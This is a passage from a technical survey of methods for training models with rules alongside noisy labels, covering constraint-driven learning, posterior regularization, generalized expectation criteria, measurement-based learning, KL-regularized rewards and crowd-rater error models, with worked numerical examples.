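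With flawed preference labels, the same formula would weaken a rule just where it was needed. For example, if most raters chose the wrong pen answer, most labels would break the rule that a correct answer should beat an incorrect one. The penalty would then be negative, and the score would reward breaking the rule. Fixing the penalty in advance avoids this, unless it is tuned to match the same raters' choices. The penalty has to come from labels there is good reason to trust, or from a judgement about the rule itself.

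### Training with rules and predicting with them

Chang and colleagues could apply the rules in step 2 of training, when labelling new text, or in both places. All the models in this table also learned from unlabelled text and mixed in the original model:

| Labelled examples | No rules | Rules in training only | Rules at prediction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 citations | 63.6% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 77.8% |
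| 20 citations | 75.0% | 79.4% | 84.0% | 86.1% |
| 300 citations | 87.1% | 88.2% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| 5 advertisements | 60.5% | 66.0% | 63.6% | 69.6% |
| 20 advertisements | 72.0% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| 100 advertisements | 77.6% | 78.6% | 81.2% | 81.7% |

With 20 labelled citations and rules used in both training and prediction, the model matched one trained on 300 labelled citations without rules or unlabelled text, at 86.1%. Additional labels reduced the benefit of training with the rules much more than the benefit of predicting with them. For a model that already predicted with the rules, training with them added 5.3 points at 5 labelled citations but only 0.1 at 300. For a model already trained with the rules, predicting with them added 6.8 points at 5 citations and 5.3 at 300.

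The HMM's limits explain much of this. Training with rules can only improve its estimates of which fields follow one another and which words appear in each. With many human labels, these estimates are already good, but they cannot represent the rule that a title appears only once. In 2012, Chang and colleagues trained an HMM on all 300 training citations plus the 100 test citations. It got only 95.6% of the test tokens right, even though its training data included the correct labels for them. Applying the rules at prediction time raised this to 99.2%.

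*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023), which Roth also co-authored, proved results about both uses. It considers a classifier $f$ that picks from a fixed set of labels, and a rule that forbids some labels for each input. $V(f)$ is the average probability the classifier gives to forbidden labels. $V_{\text{true}}$ is the share of inputs whose true label breaks the rule.

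For training, they analysed a penalty of $\rho V(f)$ added to the classifier's average error. The penalty steers training away from models that often break the rule. With fewer models to choose from, there is less room to fit accidents of the training set. The cost is a bias towards obedient models that may be less accurate. The extra error can be as large as

$$\rho\,\big(V(f_0) - V(f_\infty)\big)$$

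where $f_0$ is the most accurate model available and $f_\infty$ is the one that breaks the rule least. The bias can appear even when the rule is always true, because a limited model may have to give up accuracy elsewhere in order to obey. More labels reduce the danger of fitting accidents but leave the bias in place, so training with rules helps most when labels are scarce.

For prediction, they analysed a penalty $\mu$ subtracted from the score of every forbidden label. Wang and colleagues proved that some positive penalty improves the classifier if and only if $V(f) > V_{\text{true}}$, that is, if the model breaks the rule more often than the truth does. They measured improvement by cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability given to the true label. The improvement is at least

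$$V(f)\,(1-e^{-\mu}) - \mu V_{\text{true}}$$

Suppose a model gives forbidden labels 20% of the probability, while true labels break the rule 5% of the time. The guaranteed gain is largest when the penalty $\mu$ is $\ln 4$, about 1.4, and disappears once $\mu$ passes about 3.9. An infinite penalty gives zero probability to every true label that breaks the rule, which makes the cross-entropy loss infinite. If the rule is never wrong, an infinite penalty is best.

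This gives a principled way to set the weight that Chang and colleagues tuned by hand, since it depends on two measurable rates, though measuring $V_{\text{true}}$ again requires trustworthy labels. The condition is also consistent with the table above. An HMM can't learn the rules however many labels it sees, so it continues to break them more often than the true labels do, and correcting it at prediction time continues to help. The condition applies less directly to training, because Wang and colleagues studied a penalty on the model's probabilities, while Chang and colleagues relabelled text.

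Using a rule in training can also interfere with using it at prediction time. Suppose true labels break the rule 5% of the time and some available model never breaks it. With a training penalty $\rho$ of 20 or more, the trained model already follows the rule more often than the true labels do, so applying the rule again at prediction time cannot improve the results.

Developers can also enforce the rules during training, so that the model learns only what the rules don't supply. Wang and colleagues proved that, if the rules are never wrong, the best model trained this way is at least as good as one that has the rules applied only after training. In the 2012 perceptron experiments, however, adding hard rules only at prediction time did better in seven of eight comparisons. Those experiments used small training sets and rules that were sometimes wrong.

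### Models that learn the rules themselves

Newer models can often learn such rules from labelled data. Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification*, used 11 datasets in which each item has several true-or-false labels, such as whether a song is danceable. They compared a simple neural network, which predicts each label separately, with a sequential model that takes earlier labels into account. On four datasets, the simple network broke at least one rule in 10% to 20% of its predictions. The sequential model almost never did, although it was trained without the rules. Enforcing the rules at prediction time barely changed its accuracy, as Wang and colleagues' condition would suggest.

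*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) reports a similar result on artificial tasks with true-or-false labels. A sequential model that was not given the rules was the most accurate and broke almost none of them. When predictions needed repair, an exact solver did better than approximate correction methods built into the network.

Buleshnyi and colleagues also tried a form of relabelling, in which the trained model labelled further examples under the rules and then learned from them. When they withheld 95% of the human labels, relabelling lowered accuracy on nine of the 11 datasets, by up to 4.35 points. Chang and colleagues had seen their largest gains when labels were that scarce. However, Buleshnyi and colleagues relabelled each example only once and did not average the new model with the original. They also did not test relabelling without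 rules, so the loss may have come from the model's own labelling errors, as happened with 300 citations in 2007.

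## Posterior regularization and the methods it unifies

Constraint-driven learning uses only one or a few complete labellings of each text, and someone has to choose or estimate a penalty for each rule. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) describes a method that keeps the whole probability distribution over labellings. The designer specifies how often a rule should hold, and the method calculates how strongly to enforce it. The paper also derives constraint-driven learning and a method called generalized expectation criteria as approximations to a Bayesian calculation that weighs rules and labels by their reliability.

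### The set of allowed distributions

The framework covers models with observed inputs $X$ and hidden labels $Y$. The model's parameters $\theta$ determine its posterior, $p_\theta(Y \mid X)$. A designer writes a rule by choosing a function $\phi(X,Y)$ that counts something about a labelling, and a bound $b$ on its average value. The allowed distributions are those that respect the bound:

$$Q = \{\, q(Y) : \mathbb{E}_q[\phi(X,Y)] \le b \,\}$$

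Ganchev and colleagues illustrate this with part-of-speech tagging, in which a hidden Markov model labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The designer knows that every sentence should contain at least one verb. The definition uses an "at most" form, so $\phi$ is minus the number of verbs and $b$ is −1.

Take the sentence "Dogs bark", in which either word could be a noun or a verb. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

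| Tagging | Verbs | Model's posterior | Multiplied by | Projected posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun, noun | 0 | 50% | 1 | 26.4% |
| noun, verb | 1 | 35% | 2.24 | 41.3% |
| verb, noun | 1 | 5% | 2.24 | 5.9% |
| verb, verb | 2 | 10% | 5 | 26.4% |

The model's posterior averages 0.6 verbs, so it lies outside $Q$. To find the closest distribution with an average of one verb, the projection multiplies each tagging's probability by 2.24 once for each verb it contains, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

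That recipe is general. To minimize the KL divergence subject to the bound, give each constraint a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and set the derivative with respect to each $q(Y)$ to zero. This gives $\ln q(Y) = \ln p_\theta(Y \mid X) - \lambda \cdot \phi(X,Y) + \text{constant}$, or

$$q^*(Y) = \frac{p_\theta(Y \mid X)\, e^{-\lambda \cdot \phi(X,Y)}}{Z(\lambda)}$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The right multipliers are the ones that maximize $-b \cdot \lambda - \ln Z(\lambda)$. If the model already respects a bound with room to spare, its multiplier is zero and the rule has no effect. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.80, and $e^{0.80}$ is about 2.24.

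Searching for $\lambda$ is much easier than searching for $q$ directly. A 20-word sentence with 12 possible tags per word has nearly $4 \times 10^{21}$ taggings, but the verb rule needs only one multiplier. The number of verbs is a sum over words, so the multiplier applies to each word separately. The projected distribution is therefore still a hidden Markov model, and the usual algorithms work on it.

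This convenience is why the rule concerns an average. A strict rule that every tagging must contain a verb would require tracking, at each word, whether a verb had already appeared. The averaged rule avoids this tracking, but in the example it leaves a 26.4% probability on the tagging with no verb. Part of the increase in the average comes from the implausible tagging with two verbs.

### The objective and slack

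Training maximizes the following objective:

$$J_Q(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \min_{q \in Q} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Y) \,\|\, p_\theta(Y \mid X)\big)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, is the log-probability of the observed data, including any labelled examples, plus a term for prior beliefs about the parameters. The second is the distance from the model's posterior to the nearest allowed distribution (0.17 for "Dogs bark"). This term pushes the model towards parameters under which its own posterior satisfies the rule.

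Human labels enter $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ as fixed facts, and the constraints act only on the unlabelled data. So, as in constraint-driven learning, a rule can't correct a label that the designer has entered as true. For a rule to correct a preference label, the designer has to treat the rater's choice as part of the observed data $X$ and the latent true label as part of $Y$.

If two rules contradict each other, no distribution satisfies both, so $Q$ is empty and the objective has no value. Ganchev and colleagues therefore allow slack. One version lets the averages miss their bounds by a limited total amount. Another adds a penalty of $\rho$ per unit of violation. The two are equivalent in that every limit has a matching penalty that gives the same trained model.

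When the penalty is proportional to the violation, $\rho$ is the maximum value of the multiplier $\lambda$. If the designer sets $\rho$ to 0.5 in the tagging example, $\lambda$ stops at 0.5 instead of reaching 0.80, and the average number of verbs rises only to 0.84. Before rescaling, such a soft rule can multiply a probability by at most $e^\rho$ for each unit counted, however badly the model violates it.

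The framework therefore makes the hand-set weight optional and adds a number that is easier to defend. Somebody who claims that sentences average at least one verb can check a sample of sentences. Bellare, Druck and McCallum (2009), whose method has the same objective, make this argument against constraint-driven learning in *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints*. They argue that people can interpret an expected value more easily than a parameter.

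### Why the training loop never lowers the objective

The algorithm is expectation-maximization with a changed E-step. It works on a function of both the distribution $q$ and the parameters:

$$F(q,\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Y) \,\|\, p_\theta(Y \mid X)\big)$$

1. In the modified E-step, hold $\theta$ fixed and choose the $q$ in $Q$ that maximizes $F$. This is the projection.
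2. In the M-step, hold $q$ fixed and choose the $\theta$ that maximizes $F$. This is ordinary training, with the probabilities in $q$ as fractional labels.

For "Dogs bark", the model initially gives "bark" a 45% chance of being a verb. The projection raises this to 67.7%, and the M-step learns from the higher figure, so the model becomes more likely to tag "bark" as a verb in other sentences. The projection also raises the chance that "dogs" is a verb, from 15% to 32.3%, because the rule doesn't specify which word is the verb. That side effect has to be corrected by evidence from other sentences.

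The objective $J_Q(\theta)$ is the highest value of $F$ that any allowed $q$ can reach. After the E-step in round $t$, $F(q_{t+1}, \theta_t)$ therefore equals $J_Q(\theta_t)$. The M-step can't lower $F$, since keeping the old parameters is always an option. The next projection can't lower it either, since keeping the old $q$ is an option too. Hence

$$J_Q(\theta_{t+1}) \ge F(q_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) \ge F(q_{t+1},\theta_t) = J_Q(\theta_t)$$

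The guarantee applies only to the objective, so it doesn't ensure accuracy. The loop can settle at a local maximum, and if the rule is false, it will steadily move the model towards obeying it. For designers who doubt a rule, Ganchev and colleagues describe a variant whose M-step learns from a mixture of the projected and original posteriors. The mixing proportion, between 0 and 1, is another weight that the designer must set by hand.

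A simple model can learn to follow a rule that its structure can't express. Ganchev and colleagues showed this with word alignment, the task of matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation. In their French and English data, people had matched 98% of the words in clear cases one to one, but models trained by ordinary EM tended to match a rare word to four or five others. When the researchers added a rule that each source word should have at most one match on average, the model's uncertainty about how to translate a word fell from 2.0–2.6 bits of entropy to 0.6 bits, and the alignments improved. Training with this rule gave better results than using it only at prediction time, but the reverse was true of a second rule, which required the French-to-English and English-to-French models to agree.

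### Satisfied constraints and wrong labels

A rule about an average can be satisfied while individual labels are wrong. Suppose there are 100 pairs of answers, each with exactly one correct answer. For 90 pairs, the posterior gives a 97% chance that the true label favours the correct answer. For the other ten, where raters chose the wrong answer, it gives 30%. The average is 90.3%, which already satisfies a rule requiring at least 90%, so $\lambda$ is zero and all ten wrong labels remain uncorrected.

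If the designer raises the requirement to 95%, the projection multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 3.3 in every pair. The 90 sound pairs rise from 97% to about 99%, and the ten doubtful ones rise from 30% to about 58%, so they now favor the correct answer. Most of the change falls on the pairs where the posterior was less certain. This is sensible if raters make scattered errors that leave the model in doubt, but it fails if they share a bias, because a posterior that is confidently wrong needs a much larger multiplier to correct. If the ten pairs had started at 3% instead of 30%, the same multiplier would have raised them only to about 9%.

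The designer can instead write a separate constraint for each pair, such as requiring a probability of at least 90% for its correct answer. This fixes individual labels but no longer allows exceptions.

### Noisy labels as a constraint

Ganchev and colleagues came closest to correcting labels in an experiment on parsing. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on. In "dogs bark loudly", both "dogs" and "loudly" depend on "bark". Training a parser normally requires sentences that linguists have marked up, which most languages lack. The researchers built parsers for Bulgarian and Spanish by transferring links from English.

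The experiments used translated subtitles for Bulgarian and translated European Parliament proceedings for Spanish. A parser analysed the English sentences, and an alignment model matched their words to words in the other language. If one English word depended on another, the matching foreign words received the same link as a label. Many of these labels were wrong, because the parser and the aligner made mistakes and the languages differ in structure. Many other words had no label.

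The researchers put the borrowed links into a constraint instead of training on them as if they were true. The new parser had to reproduce at least 90% of each sentence's borrowed links on average. If a sentence had ten, their probabilities had to add up to at least nine.

Suppose the parser gives nine of the ten links a probability of 95% and the tenth only 10%. The total is 8.65, so the projection has to raise it. If we ignore the requirement that the links form a tree, the projection multiplies the odds of every link by about 2.3. The tenth link ends at about 20%, and the parser still rejects it. A requirement of 100% would have forced the parser to accept it.

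For comparison, the researchers built a complete parse of each sentence by adding the borrowed links in random order, skipping any that conflicted, and then attaching the leftover words at random. They trained a parser on the result as if it were correct. They tried two kinds of model. A discriminative model gives the probability of a parse for a given sentence, and a generative model also gives the probability of the sentence. The table shows the share of words attached to the right word after training on 10,000 sentences:

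| Model and language | Borrowed links treated as labels | Borrowed links as a 90% constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, Bulgarian | 63.8% | 66.9% |
| Discriminative, Spanish | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| Generative, Bulgarian | 66.5% | 67.8% |
| Generative, Spanish | 68.2% | 69.5% |

The constraint raised scores by 1.3 to 3.1 points. Without borrowed links, the generative model reached at most 55.4% for Bulgarian and 41.7% for Spanish, so even very noisy labels helped.

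The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of doubting the labels, because only the baseline had to learn from random guesses about the leftover words. Results for a 100% constraint would have separated the two effects, but Ganchev and colleagues did not report any. They also did not count how many of the links their parser rejected were wrong.

They chose the 90% figure without using any correct parses. They trained parsers with different thresholds on half of the translated text and kept the threshold whose parser reproduced the most borrowed links in the other half. This method is practical when no trustworthy labels exist, but it measures agreement with the noisy labels, so a threshold would score higher if its parser reproduced errors that the aligner made consistently.

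Applying the threshold to each sentence also limits how much the parser can correct. If a sentence has only three borrowed links, their probabilities must add up to at least 2.7. Two correct links can contribute at most 2, so a wrong third link must keep a probability of at least 70%. The limit is stricter for preference data, where a pair often has only one label. If the posterior had to agree 90% with the rater on every pair, it could never overturn a label. The threshold has to apply across many pairs at once, so that the posterior can reject a few labels while agreeing with most.

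In another experiment, Ganchev and colleagues had no reason to trust one source more than the other. They trained two models on different features of the same text and required their predictions to agree on the unlabelled examples. The closest agreed distribution is proportional to $\sqrt{p_1(y)\,p_2(y)}$. If one model gives a binary label a probability of 90% and the other gives it 20%, the agreed probability is 60%. The more confident model has more influence whether or not its confidence is justified, so the method is better suited to combining two guesses than to correcting a guess with a check. On a task of finding noun phrases, it raised the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from 73.2 to 78.2 with 10 labelled sentences, but lowered it slightly, from 91.6 to 91.1, with 1,000.

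### Constraint-driven learning as a special case

To derive constraint-driven learning, Ganchev and colleagues required $q$ to put all its probability on a single labelling. The projection then becomes a search for the labelling with the best score:

$$\max_Y \; \ln p_\theta(Y \mid X) - \rho\, v(X,Y)$$

Here $v(X,Y)$ is the amount by which the labelling breaks the rule. This is essentially the score that Chang and colleagues used on citations and advertisements. The average over a single labelling is that labelling's own value, so the rule now applies to an actual labelling instead of a mixture of labellings.

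The drawback is that the result jumps as the penalty increases. In "Dogs bark", the tagging without a verb leads the best alternative by $\ln(0.50/0.35)$, about 0.36. A penalty below 0.36 changes nothing, while one just above it makes the model learn that "bark" is certainly a verb. Posterior regularization would shift the probabilities gradually as the penalty increased.

Bellare and colleagues compared the two approaches on citations, using the rules that Chang and colleagues had written. With five labelled citations, their method reached 74.6% accuracy and constraint-driven learning reached 71.0%. With 300, they reached 94.8% and 88.2%. Part of this advantage came from Bellare and colleagues' stronger model, a conditional random field (CRF), which can draw on many overlapping features of the text, rather than from keeping the uncertainty. Without any rules, the CRF scored 62.2% with five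 labelled citations and 94.0% with 300, so the rules helped much more when there were few labels.

### Generalized expectation criteria

McCallum, Mann and Druck (2007), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria*, wanted experts to be able to guide a model without understanding its parameters. An expert might expect, for example, that at least 70% of documents containing the word "ice" are about ice hockey and not baseball. Their method adds a score for each such expectation to the training objective. In a common form, the score is a penalty for missing a target value $b$:

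$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \rho\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\phi(X,Y)] - b\big\|$$

There is no separate distribution $q$. The penalty applies directly to the averages of the model's own predictions.

Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, studied the simplest case, in which the designer supplies only the overall proportion of each label. They found that a model can satisfy this constraint without distinguishing between examples. Given three classes with proportions of 50%, 35% and 15%, the model could assign those probabilities to every example. The proportions would match, but every example would receive the first label because it was always the most probable. Mann and McCallum reduced the problem by sharpening the model's predictions during training, so that a mixture of uncertain predictions no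 longer matched the target proportions.

They also gave the method wrong proportions. In a task of finding names in text, the largest class made up 84% of the examples, but accuracy fell only slightly when they gave the figure as 61%. The model also learned from labelled examples in these experiments, which limited the damage from a wrong target.

Collecting facts of this kind can require few labels. In *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning of Conditional Random Fields*, Mann and McCallum chose 33 informative words from apartment advertisements and estimated how often each belonged to a given field. With 257 labelled occurrences of those words, a model reached 71% accuracy. Matching that accuracy by labelling whole advertisements took more than 2,000 labelled words. They drew the labels from existing annotations, so they did not measure how long people would need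 to produce them.

The direct penalty is slow to optimize because its gradient depends on the covariance between every constraint and every feature of the model. For a CRF, computing time grows with the cube of the number of labels, compared with the square for posterior regularization. With rules about neighbouring fields, the cube becomes a fourth power. To avoid this, Bellare and colleagues introduced a separate distribution $q$ that satisfies the constraints and stays close to the model, which gave them the posterior regularization objective.

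On apartment advertisements with no fully labelled examples, the shortcut was 61.2% accurate, compared with 66.6% for the direct penalty with the same rules. Bellare and colleagues then added a rule that a field should continue from one word to the next 90% of the time, which raised the shortcut's accuracy to 68.1%. The direct penalty would have been impractically slow with that rule. In ten comparisons on document classification, each method was significantly better in a few, and neither was clearly better overall.

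### Labels and rules as noisy measurements

Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009), in *Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families*, put labels and rules on the same footing. Both are measurements of the hidden labels, and both may contain error:

$$b = \sum_i \phi(X_i, Y_i) + \text{noise}$$

If $\phi$ looks at one example only, the measurement is an ordinary label. If it counts something over the whole dataset, such as how often "bedroom" belongs to the size field, the measurement is a rule. An expert may supply the value of $b$ from experience instead of counting. The calculation treats the two in the same way. It combines a prior over the parameters, the model and the probability of the measurements:

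$$p(\theta, Y, b \mid X) = p(\theta) \, \prod_i p_\theta(Y_i \mid X_i) \; p_N(b \mid \phi(X,Y))$$

The last factor, $p_N$, is the probability of obtaining the measured value if $Y$ were the truth. It expresses how reliable each source is.

This method has the best-founded way of resolving conflicts among those that Ganchev and colleagues connect, because it weighs each source by the evidence it supplies, without anyone having to set a penalty. Suppose the model rates two answers as equally likely to be better. A rater who is right 80% of the time prefers the first, and a rule that is right 95% of the time favours the second. The rater's choice gives odds of 4 to 1 for the first answer, and the rule gives odds of 19 to 1 for the second. Combining them gives a probability of 19/23, or about 83%, that the second answer is better. That probability falls to 54% if a second independent, equally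 accurate rater also prefers the first answer, and to 23% if a third does.

The calculation depends on an accurate description of the errors. If the three raters share a taste for confident prose and would all err on the same pairs, they supply no more evidence than one rater, and the second answer's probability should stay at 83%. The framework can handle this because $p_N$ can describe errors that occur together, but somebody has to know that they do. A penalty in constraint-driven learning can represent the same information. For a single yes-or-no statement from a source that is right with probability $r$, the correct penalty for contradicting it is $\ln(r/(1-r))$, which is 1.4 for the rater and 2.9 for the rule. Liang and colleagues objected that Chang and colleagues had to set such penalties by hand, and preferred to specify the form of the noise and let the algorithm compute the multipliers.

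That example was easy because both sources referred to one pair, which has only two possible labels. If a measurement instead covers a total, such as that 950 of 1,000 true labels should favour the correct answer, the probability of any one label depends on the other 999, and a direct calculation would have to consider $2^{1000}$ labellings, about $10^{301}$. Shortcuts exist for a single count, but generally not for many overlapping measurements of structured text. The exact method must also average over all possible values of $\theta$. Ganchev and colleagues note that almost any assumption about noise, including no noise at all, makes the problem intractable.

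Liang and colleagues therefore approximated the exact method by using a single best estimate of $\theta$ and a separate distribution $q$ for the labels. They then replaced the average penalty over labellings with the penalty on the average labelling, which turns a rule about every labelling into a rule about averages. These steps lead to the posterior regularization objective. For example, if an error-free measurement shows that exactly five of ten words are verbs, the exact method allows only labellings with five verbs. The approximation also accepts an even chance of ten verbs or none, because the average is still five.

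Ganchev and colleagues traced the other methods to the same source. Each adds a different term to $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$:

| Method | Term added to $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements, exact | $\ln \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\,p_N(b \mid \phi)\,]$ | To every labelling, weighted by its probability |
| Generalized expectation | $\ln p_N(b \mid \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\phi])$ | To the model's own average |
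| Posterior regularization | $\max_q \, \ln p_N(b \mid \mathbb{E}_q[\phi]) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p_\theta)$ | To the average of a nearby distribution |
| Constraint-driven learning | $\max_Y \, \ln p_N(b \mid \phi) + \ln p_\theta(Y \mid X)$ | To one chosen labelling |

The methods can assign very different probabilities to the same tagging of "Dogs bark". If the rule that the sentence contains a verb is certain, the exact method removes the tagging without one and rescales the rest, which gives "noun, verb" 70%. Posterior regularization gives it 41%, and constraint-driven learning with a hard rule gives it 100%.

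Liang and colleagues tested their approximation on the apartment advertisements, using fully labelled advertisements together with figures for how often each of 33 words belonged to its most common field. With 100 labelled advertisements, adding the word frequencies raised accuracy from 81.5% to 82.5%, slightly above the best result for constraint-driven learning, 81.7%. With ten, it raised accuracy from 67.7% to 71.4%, below constraint-driven learning's 74.7%. The researchers assumed that the frequencies contained no error and took them from the 100 labelled advertisements, so the second result relied on more than ten labelled advertisements. The experiment shows that the method can combine sources that agree, but it doesn't test whether the method can use the reliabilities of a label and a rule to resolve a conflict between them.

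### Constraints as rewards

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*, connected posterior regularization to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. They replaced the bound on a count with a score $f(y)$ that is higher for outputs that satisfy the constraint better. The projection then finds the $q$ that maximizes

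$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_q[f(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

and its solution is $q^*(y) \propto p_\theta(y)\, e^{\alpha f(y)}$, which has the same form as before. Some reinforcement learning algorithms already used this objective, with a reward in place of $f$ and the system's previous behaviour in place of $p_\theta$. The KL term stops the behaviour from changing too quickly.

Language-model training has the same structure. In the form given in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the model $\pi$ maximizes its expected reward minus a weighted KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With $\beta$ as the weight, the best possible model is

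$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So a constraint acts as a reward, with a multiplier of $1/\beta$ for each point. DPO's implied score comes from solving this formula for $r$ and dropping a term that depends only on the prompt, since that term cancels when DPO compares two answers.

The equivalence holds for the ideal solution. In practice, the M-step trains a model to imitate samples from $q^*$, while reinforcement learning usually adjusts the model directly to increase reward. If the model can't represent $q^*$ exactly, the two methods can produce different models because they minimize the KL divergence in opposite directions.

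A still simpler procedure samples answers, discards those that fail a check and trains on the rest. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be self-consistent, describes this procedure as posterior regularization and repeating it as a hard version of EM. Discarding answers is the projection step when the rule allows no exceptions, because the closest distribution that always obeys the rule is the original with the violations removed.

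Hu and colleagues used the connection to learn parts of a constraint from data. Their method trains the constraint to give higher scores to real examples and lower scores to the model's outputs. This helps when a designer can state a rule only roughly, for instance that a generated picture of a person should have its body parts in the right places. If the real examples are flawed preference labels, however, the constraint could learn the errors it was supposed to correct.

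Turning a constraint into a reward for reinforcement learning also means that the designer sets a KL weight instead of a target, so the rate of correct answers varies by question. Suppose a verifier gives 1 point to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. If the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, a KL weight of 0.23 raises this to 95% at the optimum. On a harder question, where the reference model is right 5% of the time, the same weight gives only 80%, and reaching 95% would take a weight of 0.17. With posterior regularization, the designer sets the 95% target and the method calculates the weight for each question. The reward also leaves the preference labels unchanged. If a reward model has learned from those labels to score a wrong answer one point above the right one, adding the verifier's point only makes the two scores equal.

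## Logic rules applied to contradictory crowd labels

The earlier applications of posterior regularization treated human labels as fixed and used the rules only on unlabelled text. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied rules to the human labels themselves. The method treats the correct label of each item as unknown, estimates how reliable each rater is, and then projects the resulting posterior towards the rules. A rule can therefore overturn a label that several people gave. It can also change the estimated reliability of those people, which affects items the rule doesn't cover.

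Chen and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and news text. The model would also apply to preference labels, since a preference is a choice between two categories.

### Error rates for each rater

The rater model comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Each rater $j$ has a confusion matrix, whose entry $\pi^{(j)}_{mn}$ is the probability that the rater gives label $n$ when the true label is $m$.

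A confusion matrix holds more information than a single accuracy figure. Suppose 90% of a set of reviews are positive, and a rater marks nine in ten as positive without reading them. This rater is right 82% of the time, but the votes are worthless, because a negative review is as likely to get a positive mark as a positive one. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, derived the weight that a vote deserves when there are two categories:

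$$\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of positive items the rater marks positive, and $\beta$ is the share of negative items the rater marks negative. The careless rater has $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so the two terms cancel and the weight is zero. A rater who labels 80% of each category correctly has a weight of 2.8.

Raykar and colleagues worked on medical scans, where radiologists often disagree and only a biopsy can settle the matter. They trained a classifier on the scans at the same time as they estimated the radiologists' error rates, and used its prediction as the prior. Chen and colleagues put a neural network in that role. For an item $x$ with labels $y_j$ from several raters, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior for the true label $t$:

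$$q_a(t) \propto p_\theta(t \mid x) \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

Multiplying the raters' probabilities assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Raykar and colleagues admit that this isn't true in general, since nearly every radiologist will recognize an advanced cancer. They also assume that a rater is equally accurate on all kinds of items, although they know that some radiologists are better at finding certain lesions. Both assumptions cause more trouble when the calculation includes a logic rule.

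### The teacher-student method

Chen and colleagues took their rules and training scheme from Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*. In that method, a "student" network learns partly from labelled text and partly by imitating a "teacher", which the method creates at every training step by projecting the student's predictions towards the rules. When the system labels new text, it can use the student's predictions as they are or project them towards the rules, as in training.

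Under one sentiment rule, a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the sentiment of B, so "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" counts as positive. Hu and colleagues treated this as a soft rule.

The other rules concern named entities, such as people and organizations. Each word is tagged B-ORG if it is the first word of an organization's name, I-ORG if it is a later word in the same name, and O if it is outside any name. An I-ORG tag can follow only B-ORG or another I-ORG. This is true by definition, and Hu and colleagues made it a hard rule.

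Hu and colleagues assumed that the human labels were correct. They reported that the "but" rule raised accuracy on film reviews from 87.2% to 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, repeated the experiment from 100 random starting points and found smaller average gains. Accuracy averaged 87.7% without the rule, 88.0% for the student, 88.7% when they used the rule only at prediction time, and 88.8% with both. Almost all of the benefit came from using the rule at prediction time.

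Krishna and colleagues also asked nine new workers to judge each "but" sentence in the test set. The projection helped most on sentences that divided the workers, but it lowered average accuracy on those with the strongest agreement. A method that uses this rule to overturn human labels therefore needs to keep the near-unanimous ones.

### Combining the votes with a rule

Chen and colleagues moved the projection from the network's predictions to the posterior $q_a$, which also includes the raters' votes. Their formula is the usual projection with a penalty for violations:

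$$q_b(t) \propto q_a(t)\, \exp\Big(-\sum_l C\, w_l\, \big(1 - v_l(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

The value $v_l$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well label $t$ satisfies rule $l$. The weight $w_l$ is the rule's credibility, and $C$ sets the overall strength of the rules. For the "but" rule, $v_l$ is the probability the network assigns to sentiment $t$ when given only clause B.

Suppose two raters mark the sentence about the plot and the acting as negative and one marks it as positive. The first two are right 70% of the time and the third 80%, and the network is undecided about the sentence as a whole. Bayes' theorem then gives a 42% chance that the sentence is positive. Now suppose the network is 90% sure that "the acting is superb" is positive. With the settings Chen and colleagues used ($C = 5$ and $w = 1$), the rule multiplies the odds of a positive label by $e^4$, or about 55, which brings the projected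 probability to 98%.

The network doesn't learn from this figure directly. Its training target is a mixture of the two distributions:

$$q_f(t) = (1-k)\, q_a(t) + k\, q_b(t)$$

With $k$ at 0.5, the target is 70% positive, so the rule has reversed the label. Chen and colleagues increased $k$ during training because the network's early predictions are poor. On the reviews, $k$ started at 0.06 and would reach 0.84 by the thirtieth and last pass through the data. On the entity task, they capped it at 0.8. They call the procedure "EM-alike" and don't offer the guarantee that Ganchev and colleagues proved for their own training loop.

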